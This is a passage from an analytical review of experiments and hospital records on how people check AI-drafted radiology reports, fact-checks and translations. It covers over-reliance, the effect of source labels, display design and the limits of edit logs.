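The AI may not have caused all 67 switches. An expert might estimate 24% one day and 27% two weeks later without any advice. No group repeated the task without AI, so we don't know how many switches would have happened anyway. Experiments could mostly avoid this problem by recording a provisional judgement minutes before the AI's answer appears, which is a good reason to record one in experiments even if it turns out not to help in practice.

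Half of the images had a ten-second countdown to create time pressure. Harmful switches were no more common with the countdown, at 19 in 280 assessments in each condition. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but with so few cases this difference could be chance. There is stronger evidence that experts gave the AI's number more weight under pressure. Their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it).

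Experts also relied on the AI slightly less if they had felt sure of their estimate when working alone, or if they had more professional experience. Like the veterinary radiologists' stubbornness, this helps when the AI is wrong but hurts when it is right.

### The same advice under two names

Labelling a text as AI-written could make reviewers less careful if they trust machines too much, or more careful if they distrust them. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, separated the label from the content by having human experts write all the advice and attributing it to an AI system for some participants and to an experienced radiologist for others.

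The participants were 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Both groups were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, and the source label made no significant difference. About 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong, and another 28% rejected the wrong advice in both cases.

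Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were not significantly more accurate in those cases. A hospital that surveyed its radiologists could therefore find that they are sceptical of AI drafts and wrongly assume that they check them more carefully. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the wrong advice caused.

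A follow-up study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave a different result. All the advice was correct, and some of it came with a marking on the X-ray. For advice without a marking, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 2.1 times as high with the AI label as with the human label. With a marking, the same statistical model gives a ratio of about 1.2. The difference between labels was not significant within either group of physicians, and radiologists no longer rated AI advice as worse. Because all the advice was correct, the study could show only the benefit of a greater willingness to follow AI, and not the harm it would do when the AI is wrong.

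Software that settles disagreements might also be influenced by source labels. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes a small pilot in which AI agents gave up correct answers more often when a claim was attributed to a radiologist than when it was attributed to a software tool, though the two kinds of claim also came in different formats.

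### Second readers in breast screening

The French study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* tested a task closer to checking someone else's report. Four radiologists reviewed 220 women's mammograms with a first reader's marks already on the screen, and could confirm, dismiss or add marks. The study randomized whether the first reader was an AI or a human and, separately, whether the radiologist was told which. AI and human marks appeared as the same kind of box.

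Second readers had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first opinion if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader, because its first opinions were wrong more often.

The doubled odds may mean that the AI's mistakes were easier to recognise, rather than that radiologists are suspicious of machines, since in half of the readings they didn't know who had made the marks. Second readers removed 63% of the AI's false alarms on large benign calcifications, for instance, but only 21% of those on benign masses.

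The random disclosure is a better test of the label's effect. Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of readings when they knew the source and 13.6% when they did not. The article is unclear about whether these figures cover only AI first readers or human ones as well. In a model that included both, disclosure raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%. The second readers had received a summary of the AI's performance and typical mistakes, so when they saw the label "AI", they also knew what to look for. The label might have less effect on readers without that background.

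Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human had marked. Distrust of the AI label can't explain this, because the readers knew the source in only seven of the 13 cases. The tumours were mostly small or subtle, and the article suggests that the AI's many false alarms may have overloaded the readers.

The study's counts also allow a calculation of the miss rate and the false correction rate. Each reading here covers one breast.

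| First opinion | Readings | Wrong after second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancer | 52 | 32 (62%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 201 (51%) |
| Correct | 1,314 | 68 (5%) |

Second readers left 233 of 446 mistakes (52%) in place and changed 68 correct opinions to wrong ones. Checking was their only task in the experiment, and cancers were far more common than in ordinary screening. Earlier mammograms, which the readers did not have, would probably have prevented some false alarms. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

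### Editing text that a person wrote

In the studies so far, people judged findings and diagnoses. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) studied how a source label affects the editing of prose. They recruited 300 people with a background in computer science to edit three research abstracts each, and analysed the work of 297. Each abstract was either the published original or a version by GPT-4o, and only some participants were told which. All participants could see excerpts from the paper next to the abstract, and a bonus depended on whether reviewers accepted the edited version.

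The table gives the average size of the edits in characters.

| | Source not stated | Source stated |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written abstract | 310 | 248 |
| AI-written abstract | 245 | 211 |

Participants who were told that a person had written the abstract changed 20% less of it than those who weren't told the source, a statistically significant difference. Those told that an AI had written it changed 14% less, which was not significant. Hazra and colleagues conclude that disclosure mainly affects how people edit human text, perhaps because they feel more restraint towards a human author.

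That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Both labels reduced editing, and the reductions differ by only about 28 characters, with a rough 95% confidence interval of −51 to 106 even without accounting for each participant having edited three abstracts. The experiment gives some evidence that the label "human-written" reduces editing, but it does not show that this label reduces editing more than "AI-generated" does.

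The number of edits is also a poor measure of the number of errors caught. The researchers had not planted any errors, and many of the missing edits may have been unnecessary. Reviewers accepted 73.6% of the human-written abstracts whose editors knew the source and 73.0% of those whose editors did not, so the lighter editing did not noticeably reduce acceptance. For AI-written abstracts, acceptance was somewhat higher when editors knew the source (77.3% against 70.6%), though this difference could be due to chance.

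### What "human-validated" might do

None of these studies tests the effect of labelling one column of a comparison interface "human-validated", and their results are mixed. People edited a text less when they knew a person had written it, but physicians followed wrong advice about as often whether it seemed to come from a person or a machine. Second readers corrected more mistakes when they knew whose work they were checking.

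"Human-validated" is a stronger label than "human-written" because it implies that someone has already checked the report. A busy reviewer may then spend her time checking the AI-suggested report instead. In the invented case, she might change the AI's correct "left" to the radiologist's "right" without opening the X-ray.

Relying on the label is reasonable when a reviewer has to guess, because approved human reports had fewer critical errors than AI reports in the MAIRA-X audit. But the label may also encourage her to guess when she could check the image. This would do the most harm when the validated report is wrong and the AI draft is right, which is when the draft could have improved on the human report.

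The label also leaves out how the report was written. A validated report may be an edited AI draft, in which case its agreement with the AI column is only weak evidence that either is correct. A label such as "written without seeing the AI draft" or "edited from the AI draft" would be more informative. Neither would stop the reviewer from trusting the human column too much, but she would know how much weight to give agreement between the columns.

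Researchers could test the effect of the label by planting errors in both columns and showing different reviewers the same pair of reports with the labels in place, swapped or removed. They would then count missed errors and false corrections separately for each column. If the "human-validated" label makes reviewers less careful, they should miss more errors in whichever column carries it. The researchers would also have to vary which column comes first, so that they don't mistake an effect of reading order for an effect of the label.

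## The effect of what is shown beside the AI draft

Reading order and labels affect how a reviewer treats a second text, but the content of that text should matter more. No published trial seems to have directly compared reviewers who edit an AI draft alone with reviewers who edit it with an independent or validated human report beside it.

Two of the studies already described came close to testing the effect of showing reviewers a second report. The senior radiologists in *From Bench to Bedside* had two reports on each patient, but no group of seniors worked from the AI-assisted report alone. The readers in the study by Verdone and colleagues compared pairs of reports but didn't have to decide which one was right.

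The closest experiments put other material beside an AI's answer, such as quoted evidence, a competing answer, the AI's reasoning or a translation back into the reader's own language. AI systems wrote or selected almost all of this material, so the experiments can't show what a second human author would add. They do show which kinds of material help people notice that an AI is wrong, and how much the same material worsens their judgments when the AI is right.

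### Ten displays for one fact-checking task

The most informative of these experiments is in Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked people recruited online to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They also built an AI fact-checker for the same task. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as a confidence score.

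The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rating. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3% of the time. The main comparison of displays uses these 280 sentences because people could add the most on them.

The researchers split the participants into ten groups of about 72. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections from the fact-checker's output, and one saw two opposing cases side by side. Everyone could also search the web. The table gives the share of correct ratings for some of the groups or, where no percentage is available, the result of the statistical comparison with unaided raters.

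| Shown to the raters | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | No clear change | 86% | Worse |
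| The same plus confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Two opposed cases | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the reasoning and the verdict were the most accurate when the AI was right, but they did worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled the benefit. Raters who saw only a verdict also did better when the AI was right, and slightly but not significantly worse when it was wrong. Search results with quotations were the only display that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, and raters who saw them did no worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

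A likely reason is that a quotation can be useful even if the AI draws the wrong conclusion from it. The researchers told participants that the quoted text was guaranteed to come from the web page, though it might be irrelevant or untrustworthy. Raters who saw the quotation without the AI's verdict had to decide for themselves what it implied.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Evidence beat no assistance with a p-value of 0.023, but nine displays were compared with the same baseline, and a strict correction for that would require a value below about 0.006. The figures for unaided raters are also slightly inconsistent. If the AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, accuracies of 71.3% when it was right and 61.5% when it was wrong should average about 67.4%, not 69.3%. The same calculation for the evidence group gives the published 73.3%. Unequal numbers of ratings per sentence might explain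 some of the gap. The overall gain is therefore probably between 4 and 6 points. If the 61.5% figure is too low, the evidence group may have done slightly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

The claim of no harm also rests on only about 110 sentences, with roughly 470 ratings per group. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 2.5-point difference runs from −4 to 9 points, and would be wider if it accounted for repeated ratings of the same sentence. Serious harm is unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a drop of two or three points.

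### Evidence stopped helping with practice

Jain and colleagues then repeated the evidence display with 264 participants to get more ratings per sentence. The majority verdict was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Using these verdicts for the 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy on the full set, compared with 89.3% using the unaided ratings from the start of the project.

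Some of that gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again and no unaided group worked alongside them. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3% without any evidence display. Up to half of the two-point gain could therefore have come from better raters. (Weaker participants may also have dropped out, which would look the same as learning.)

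The quotations no longer measurably helped these practised raters on the 280 sentences. The fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered the odds of a correct rating by about 27%.

This is discouraging for radiology, where reviewers have years of practice. A radiologist may gain little from material selected by an AI, and its verdicts may still make her less accurate. But checking sentences online for a few hours is not much like medical training, and an independent human report would contain another expert's observations rather than material selected by an AI. The AI was also unsure about the sentences being checked. Jain and colleagues found that the display that worked best on such sentences was not the best on the full set, where the AI was right much more often.

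### Two opposed cases

The display with two opposed cases most resembles a comparison interface. One column argued that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, each with search results, quotations and reasoning. Raters did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than people who were shown nothing. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the display. The display also did significantly worse than search results and quotations alone.

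The two opposed cases were designed to disagree about every sentence, so a disagreement gave no reason to suspect one sentence more than another. Two independent reports agree on most findings and disagree more often where one of them is wrong. People may therefore still be able to use disagreements between independent reports, even though the opposed cases failed.

Seeing both sides of an argument may not be enough to settle it. Jain and colleagues report that in earlier experiments, debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge did not. A reviewer who has no access to the source may be in the same position as that judge. A radiologist with the X-ray on her screen already has the evidence that both reports describe, though she may not have looked at the right part of it.

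### The AI's two best answers

Showing the answers that an AI rates most likely is less artificial than making it argue both sides. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. Jain led this project too. The participants, again members of the public recruited online, answered questions from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, reading comprehension and detecting deception. They saw the model's top two answers, each with a short explanation, before answering.

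The researchers tested this on questions the model was unsure about. The next table gives the share of human answers that were correct on the 122 evaluation questions.

| | Unaided | Two answers shown | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points (5.8 to 29.0) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (−2.2 to 12.7) |
| All | 28.4% | 38.3% | 9.9 points |

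With the two answers on screen, people were about as accurate as the AI alone, which was right on 37.7% of these questions. Most of the gain came from questions the AI had answered correctly. The second row is more relevant to a reviewer whose job is to find the AI's mistakes, and it shows no significant improvement.

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. But people did slightly better with the AI than without it, so this isn't over-reliance in the strict sense. The researchers also point out that participants adopted an AI suggestion in 61% of cases when the AI was wrong. Of those answers, 22% were still correct, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was right. That is no worse than the 19.3% that unaided participants achieved on the same questions, although people who adopt a suggestion may differ from those who don't.

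The evidence of harm is better for particular questions. The researchers sorted some of the full set of 191 low-confidence questions by whether either suggestion was right and how most participants answered. On 15 questions, most unaided participants were right, but most of those who saw two wrong suggestions were wrong. On 24 questions, participants did better by adopting a correct suggestion. With so few answers per question, some of these majorities would have changed by chance, but both effects seem real.

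Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much work it takes to check a suggestion. A suggested answer to a question about a long text gives the reader something specific to look for, so the answer is quick to confirm. On tedious logic puzzles, checking the suggestion takes as much effort as solving the puzzle, and people seem to have used the suggestion as a shortcut. In the invented X-ray case, "nodule in the right upper lobe" would be a useful entry in the second column because it names a place to look, whereas confirming "the lungs are clear" would take a search of both lungs.

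Participants also seemed to favour the first of the two suggestions. On some of the difficult science and reasoning questions where people failed to adopt a correct suggestion, the correct one was often second. This observation comes from reading through a small number of questions rather than from varying the order. Favouring the first answer is also reasonable if the AI ranks its answers well. A fixed order would be harder to justify in a comparison interface, because a column's position does not indicate its accuracy.

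The same study split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and asked people to answer those the model was unsure about. The model then combined the answers. This didn't significantly change accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. On the deception questions, the model often produced subquestions about the topic of a conversation, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. Software that splits a report into statements would likewise miss any finding the report leaves out.

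### Contradictions that readers overlook

Marking or displaying a disagreement helps only if the reader acts on it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observed how people respond when an AI's explanation contradicts its own answer. They gave 308 people difficult two-option questions with prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

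Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. Participants were right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it was wrong but consistent.

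The contradiction therefore seems to have helped, but about 70% of participants still gave the AI's wrong answer. Accuracy was close to the 27% that people achieved when the AI gave a wrong answer with no explanation. So the contradictions may have done little more than remove the extra credibility that an explanation gives a wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues didn't manipulate the contradictions, so they were comparing three questions that had them with nine that didn't. Perhaps more people already doubted that two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, for example. A controlled test would use the same question with and without the contradiction. It should also include contradictions in explanations of correct answers, which never occurred in this study, to show whether contradictions make readers more accurate or just more suspicious.

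The experiment did vary explanations and links. The next table shows how often participants were right.

| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links alone gave the best results when the AI was wrong, much as quotations did in the fact-checking experiment. Adding an explanation raised accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. On these figures, adding the explanation would produce more correct answers overall if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, although readers would catch fewer of its mistakes. A hospital might still prefer links alone, since some mistakes are far more dangerous than others.

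Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, and those who had links but didn't click were right 24.2%. People who click are probably more careful in general, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. If reviewers treat a second report the same way, many will leave it unread unless the interface draws their attention to it.

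### Reasoning beside an X-ray report

One experiment put extra material beside AI-written radiology reports and looked for errors. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes ARIVE, a system that writes out its reasoning before writing a chest X-ray report. It goes through the chest region by region, describing each one and cropping in on some for a closer view.

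One radiologist reviewed ARIVE's reports on 100 cases with the X-ray on the screen. Two weeks later, the radiologist reviewed the same reports with the reasoning shown as well.

| | Report and X-ray | With the reasoning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Reports flagged as containing a significant error | 8 | 11 |
| Median review time | 24.5 seconds | 42.5 seconds |

All eight reports flagged in the first session were flagged again in the second. Huang and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence that the reasoning may help reviewers find errors, but acknowledge that the reasoning slowed the review.

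The evidence may be too weak to call even "preliminary", because only three verdicts changed. If each had been equally likely to change in either direction, all three would have changed in the same direction a quarter of the time. The study also counted the radiologist's own judgements, with no independent check on the three extra flags, so some or all of those flags could be false alarms.

The fixed order is an even bigger problem. The radiologist saw every X-ray again in the second session, and two weeks might not be long enough to forget a report that had already raised doubts. Someone who spends 73% longer on a case might also find more errors even without any reasoning to read. The same radiologist graded the quality of the reasoning on these 100 cases, and if that happened before the second session, the radiologist had already seen the material.

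With only one reader, nobody can tell whether a different radiologist would have found more or fewer errors. The MAIRA-X reviewers rarely made the same corrections even when they had the same reports and images. A convincing test would need planted errors and several radiologists. Half of them would see the reasoning in the first session and half in the second, and another group would review the reports twice without seeing the reasoning.

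The low number of flags is also surprising. In a separate sample of 100 cases, an experienced radiologist graded half of ARIVE's reports 3 or lower out of 5, meaning they needed more than minor edits. That task was different because the radiologist had the reason for the scan and, where available, the earlier image and report, and the two samples may also have differed in difficulty. But a reviewer who spends 25 seconds per report and flags 8% of reports may well have missed some errors.

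If the reasoning did help, it probably wasn't by contradicting the report. The researchers used a language model to compare 597 claims in the reports with the reasoning that preceded them. The reasoning fully supported 95.8% of the claims, partly supported 3.9% and contradicted two. In one published example, ARIVE describes a mildly enlarged heart in its reasoning and repeats this in the report, although the original human report did not mention it. A reviewer who checks the report against the reasoning would find that they agree and might become more confident in the mistake.

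Reviewers who compare ARIVE's report with its reasoning could catch findings that the reasoning describes but the report omits. ARIVE omitted 23 of 449 positive or uncertain findings in this way, including eight involving medical devices and five involving pneumonia, though the finding in the reasoning may itself be wrong. The cropped images could also help by pointing the reviewer to the relevant part of the X-ray. However, the radiologist graded the choice of regions lower than the other aspects of the reasoning, partly because the crops cut off parts of the heart and left lung.

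### Translating a draft back

A physician who can't read Chinese can't directly check a Chinese translation. A common workaround is back-translation, in which software translates the result back into English so that she can compare it with the original. She then has two texts side by side and knows that the original says what she meant.

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, compared this with an automatic quality estimate. They used Google Translate to translate 28 sentences from emergency patients' hospital discharge instructions into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged which translations were adequate and how dangerous the errors were. The error rate isn't representative, because the researchers deliberately chose sentences likely to cause problems and the translation software is now several years old.

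Sixty-five physicians who knew no Chinese first decided, without help, whether they would give each translation to a patient. They then decided again, 35 of them with a back-translation and the other 30 with a quality label showing how much of the meaning the translation preserved.

Back-translation was much better at exposing dangerous errors. The next table shows how often physicians correctly refused to use some of the faulty translations.

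| Subject of the instruction | Clinical risk | Back-translation | Quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy and its drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Fluid drained from a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |

Even so, back-translation did not improve the physicians' decisions overall. The main measure weighted each right or wrong decision by the physician's confidence, so random answers would average about zero. The same physicians scored 7.9 unaided and 8.6 with back-translation. With the quality label, the score rose from 11.2 to 19.6.

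Physicians did better with back-translation when the translation was inadequate and with the quality label when it was adequate. Those shown a back-translation thus refused more bad translations, but they seem to have lost about as much by rejecting good ones or being less sure of them. A comparison interface could likewise reduce missed errors but increase false corrections. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Wrongly withholding a translation leaves the patient without written instructions in Chinese, while a wrong dose could be far worse.

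The label was also wrong for two of the nine translations with at least moderate clinical risk, marking them as consistent with the original. A physician who saw only the label could not have discovered this, but one with a back-translation could see that something had gone wrong. After the experiment, physicians said they would most like a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and medically relevant error categories. The first of these, on its own, gives them no way to check whether it is right.

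Back-translation can introduce new errors or hide existing ones. Mehandru and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people wrote to a hotel in a language they didn't know. Back-translation made them much more confident but didn't improve the translations.

*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) distinguishes explicit feedback, which assesses a translation's quality, from implicit feedback, which leaves the user to compare the original with the result. It classes highlighted errors and written explanations as explicit, and back-translations and question-and-answer tables as implicit. Such a table might list the question "Which drug should the patient take?" with the answers according to the original and the translation. For X-ray reports, a table like this could compactly show that one report gives "left" and the other "right".

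With word-level highlights, a mistake that the software misses looks the same as correct text. The marked findings in the CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues have the same problem. Research on highlighting uncertain passages in AI answers has had mixed results. According to Kim and colleagues, some ways of communicating uncertainty help people decide when to rely on an answer and others don't.

### Which material is independent of the draft

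Agreement and disagreement are informative only if they depend on whether the draft is right. The earlier model of a single finding makes this easier to see. As before, the AI draft is wrong with chance a, the human report with chance h, and both with chance b. Then

share of the draft's errors with a visible disagreement = (a − b)/a

share of its correct statements with a visible disagreement = (h − b)/(1 − a)

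The next table again assumes that each report is wrong 10% of the time. The last two rows are idealised versions of the ARIVE reasoning and the opposed fact-checking cases.

| Beside the AI draft | Errors with a disagreement | Correct statements with a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human report with independent mistakes | 90% | 10% |
| Human report whose author deferred to the draft half the time | 45% | 5% |
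| Text that repeats the draft | 0% | 0% |
| Opposing case for every statement | 100% | 100% |

In the last two rows, the percentages are the same for errors and correct statements, so the reviewer learns nothing from whether the texts agree. She has to judge the arguments or look at the source, as she would with the draft alone. With an independent human report, a disagreement is nine times as likely when the draft is wrong as when it is right. The ratio is the same when the human author partly deferred to the draft, but the comparison then exposes only half as many errors.

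Most of the material shown in these experiments falls between the extremes. The AI's explanation usually repeats its answer, though it may contain a contradiction that reveals the mistake. Its second-best answer is sometimes right, but it comes from the same model and the same reading of the question.

Quoted evidence is different because someone other than the AI wrote it. The AI still chooses which quotations to show, so a reader can't assume the selection is complete. Back-translation is machine-made, but the physician compares it with her own original. When the two differ, she knows the original has the meaning she intended, even if she can't tell which translation step caused the difference.

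An independent human report has neither of these advantages over a draft. It is a second set of conclusions, and the reviewer doesn't know in advance which set is right. It can add a different observer's mistakes and discoveries, including the nodule that the AI left out. In radiology, the counterpart of a quotation or an original text is the X-ray itself, along with earlier scans and test results. If the interface opened the relevant part of the image for each disagreement, the reviewer could see the evidence when deciding between "left" and "right".

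## What records from hospitals and police departments show

Most of the experiments described so far took place outside ordinary work. Hospitals and police departments that use AI drafts every day could learn from far more cases if their software kept the AI draft, the reviewer's edits and the approved report. These records would show what reviewers changed, but not whether the changes were right or whether reviewers read the passages they left alone.

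### What an edit log leaves out

The AI draft for the invented X-ray correctly puts the fluid on the left but wrongly reports a fractured rib. The reviewer can edit or leave each statement, which gives four cases.

| | Correct statement (fluid on the left) | Wrong statement (fractured rib) |
|---|---|---|
| Not edited | Stays correct, whether or not she read it | Missed error |
| Edited | Harmless rewording or false correction | Error caught, or replaced with another one |

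An edit log shows what a reviewer changed but not whether she checked the rest. If she approves a draft unchanged, the log looks the same whether she checked every sentence or none. If the draft omits a nodule, the log shows the omission only if she adds the nodule.

Two hospitals with identical logs can have very different miss rates. For example, each might review 1,000 statements from AI drafts, 100 of which are wrong, and edit 100 of the 1,000.

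| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that fixed an error | 90 | 20 |
| Edits that only changed the wording | 10 | 80 |
| Errors left in unedited statements | 10 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 80% |

To tell these hospitals apart, an auditor has to check a sample of statements, including unedited ones, against the X-rays. Comparing the approved report with the stored draft then shows whether the reviewer missed an error that was already in the draft or introduced it herself. Without the draft, the auditor can count the errors in the approved report but can't tell where they came from.

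Timestamps help identify inadequate review only in extreme cases, such as when a reviewer approves a long report two seconds after opening it and so can't have read it. A reviewer who takes three minutes may still have spent that time on the wrong sentence and missed an error elsewhere.

### X-ray reports at Northwestern

The Northwestern study by Huang and colleagues is the most detailed account of AI-drafted X-ray reports in routine care. Between November 2023 and April 2024, a model trained on the 12-hospital system's own X-rays wrote a draft within seconds of each examination. Participating radiologists could load the draft as a template and edit it, but they had to attest that they had interpreted the images independently. The model is tiny by current standards, with about 200 million parameters, so the study is more useful as evidence about reviewing than about the quality of AI drafts.

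The researchers compared 11,980 readings that used a draft with the same number of earlier readings, matched by radiologist and by whether the X-ray showed the chest. Nobody assigned drafts at random, so the radiologists may have used drafts more often on cases where they expected them to help. A control group of radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no significant change in speed over the period.

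Average documentation time fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds, but the margin of error on that 29-second difference is large, at 21.5 seconds.

The benefit was also very uneven. The supplement by Huang and colleagues gives each radiologist's average times, and 7 of the 22 were slower with drafts. The average saving across radiologists is 28.5 seconds, close to the published figure, but the average across readings is only about 18 seconds, because two of the three busiest radiologists saved less than three seconds per reading. The third cut their average time from 143.5 to 84.8 seconds and accounts for nearly 80% of the total time saved. Without that radiologist, the saving drops to about 5 seconds per reading.

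Huang and colleagues found that the result stayed significant when they removed any one radiologist. But their estimate is close to the average per radiologist, which one busy radiologist can't change much. To estimate how many hours it would save, a hospital needs the average per reading.

### Did accuracy change?

To judge accuracy, the researchers sampled 800 approved reports, half written with an AI draft and half without. Other radiologists interpreted the images themselves and then scored each report from 1 to 4, without knowing whether its author had used AI. A 4 meant the report described all findings appropriately, and a 2 meant it got something critical wrong. Neither the scores nor the types of error the reviewers named, such as omissions, differed significantly between the two groups.

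This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because the reviewers looked at the images, but it doesn't show that the drafts are safe. The sample was large enough to detect a small shift in the average score, but rare and dangerous errors barely affect an average. If 3% of reports had a critical error, as in the original human reports in the MAIRA-X audit, 400 reports would contain about 12, and a 50% increase would add only six. The reviewers also gave the same score to only 61% of the reports, so their disagreements could have hidden a modest change.

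Huang and colleagues also counted addenda, which are corrections that radiologists attach to a report after signing it, and found 16 among the earlier reports and 17 among those written with drafts. They take this as a sign that quality did not change, but an error leads to an addendum only if somebody notices it. Roughly one in 700 reports had an addendum, so addenda probably capture only a small fraction of mistakes. The confirmed rate of critical errors in the MAIRA-X audit's human reports was about eight times as high, though that audit included many difficult X-rays.

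### The count that Northwestern could still make

Northwestern's software logged all the drafts and final reports, and the study uses these records to measure how much the radiologists changed the drafts. The number of words they added, deleted or replaced came to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

In some of the published examples, radiologists made important corrections to the draft. One added a new, poorly defined nodular opacity in the right lung that was missing from the draft. Another changed the description of fluid in the lungs from improved to "unchanged".

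The study doesn't count the draft errors that survived into final reports. The researchers could have started fairly easily, because the peer reviewers had to explain every score below 4. For each disputed statement in a report written with AI, the researchers could have checked whether it was already in the draft, to separate errors the radiologist missed from those the radiologist introduced. To calculate a miss rate, they would also have needed to count the errors that the radiologists removed.

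In a separate test, the researchers compared AI drafts with radiologists' final reports for one finding, an unexpected pneumothorax that needed urgent attention. Software searched the drafts for 97,651 X-rays without alerting any clinicians. It flagged 78 cases, and the final reports confirmed 56 of them. Radiologists notified the clinical team of 33 such cases, of which the software had flagged 24. In eight of the nine cases it had not flagged, the radiologist described the pneumothorax as small, suspected or uncertain, while the AI draft stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

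The stored drafts also showed human mistakes. One patient was sent home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist spotted it. But because the researchers treated the final report as correct, they would not have counted a pneumothorax that both the AI and the radiologist missed.

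The same group has since studied AI drafts for CT scans. The study covers 52,230 scans and again compares radiologists' readings before and after they began using drafts, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025). A larger archive makes time estimates more precise, but someone would still have to check the scans to find missed errors.

### Patient messages in live use

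Doctors and nurses seem to ignore most AI drafts of replies to patients. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of which tested GPT-4 in live use inside Epic's medical records software. Clinicians could click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply", and three of these seven pilots recorded how often they chose the draft.

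| Pilot | AI drafts | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 9,621 | 20% |
| English and colleagues | 21,323 | 12% |
| Afshar and colleagues, first two periods | 7,605 | 17.5% |
| Afshar and colleagues, follow-up | 2,573 | 35.8% |

The review's text puts average use at no more than 20%, but that figure leaves out the follow-up in the review's own table, where use was higher. The increase may have come from a change in who took part, since Afshar and colleagues had added 17 nurses to the original 27 physicians. In the pilot by English and colleagues, nurses were more likely than physicians to recommend the tool.

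These numbers complicate the four cases above, because a clinician can also reject the whole draft. She may have spotted a dangerous error, disliked the tone or never looked at it. If she reads the draft and then starts a blank reply, the software records no use of AI, although the draft may have influenced what she writes. The log then makes her reply look like independent human text when it is not.

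Most of the drafts that clinicians used seem to have needed editing. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. If that is a share of all drafts, including those they ignored, it is roughly one in seven of the drafts used. In Biro's simulation, over a third of physicians sent each faulty reply unedited. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients, but those in the pilot may also have discarded the worst drafts rather than edit them.

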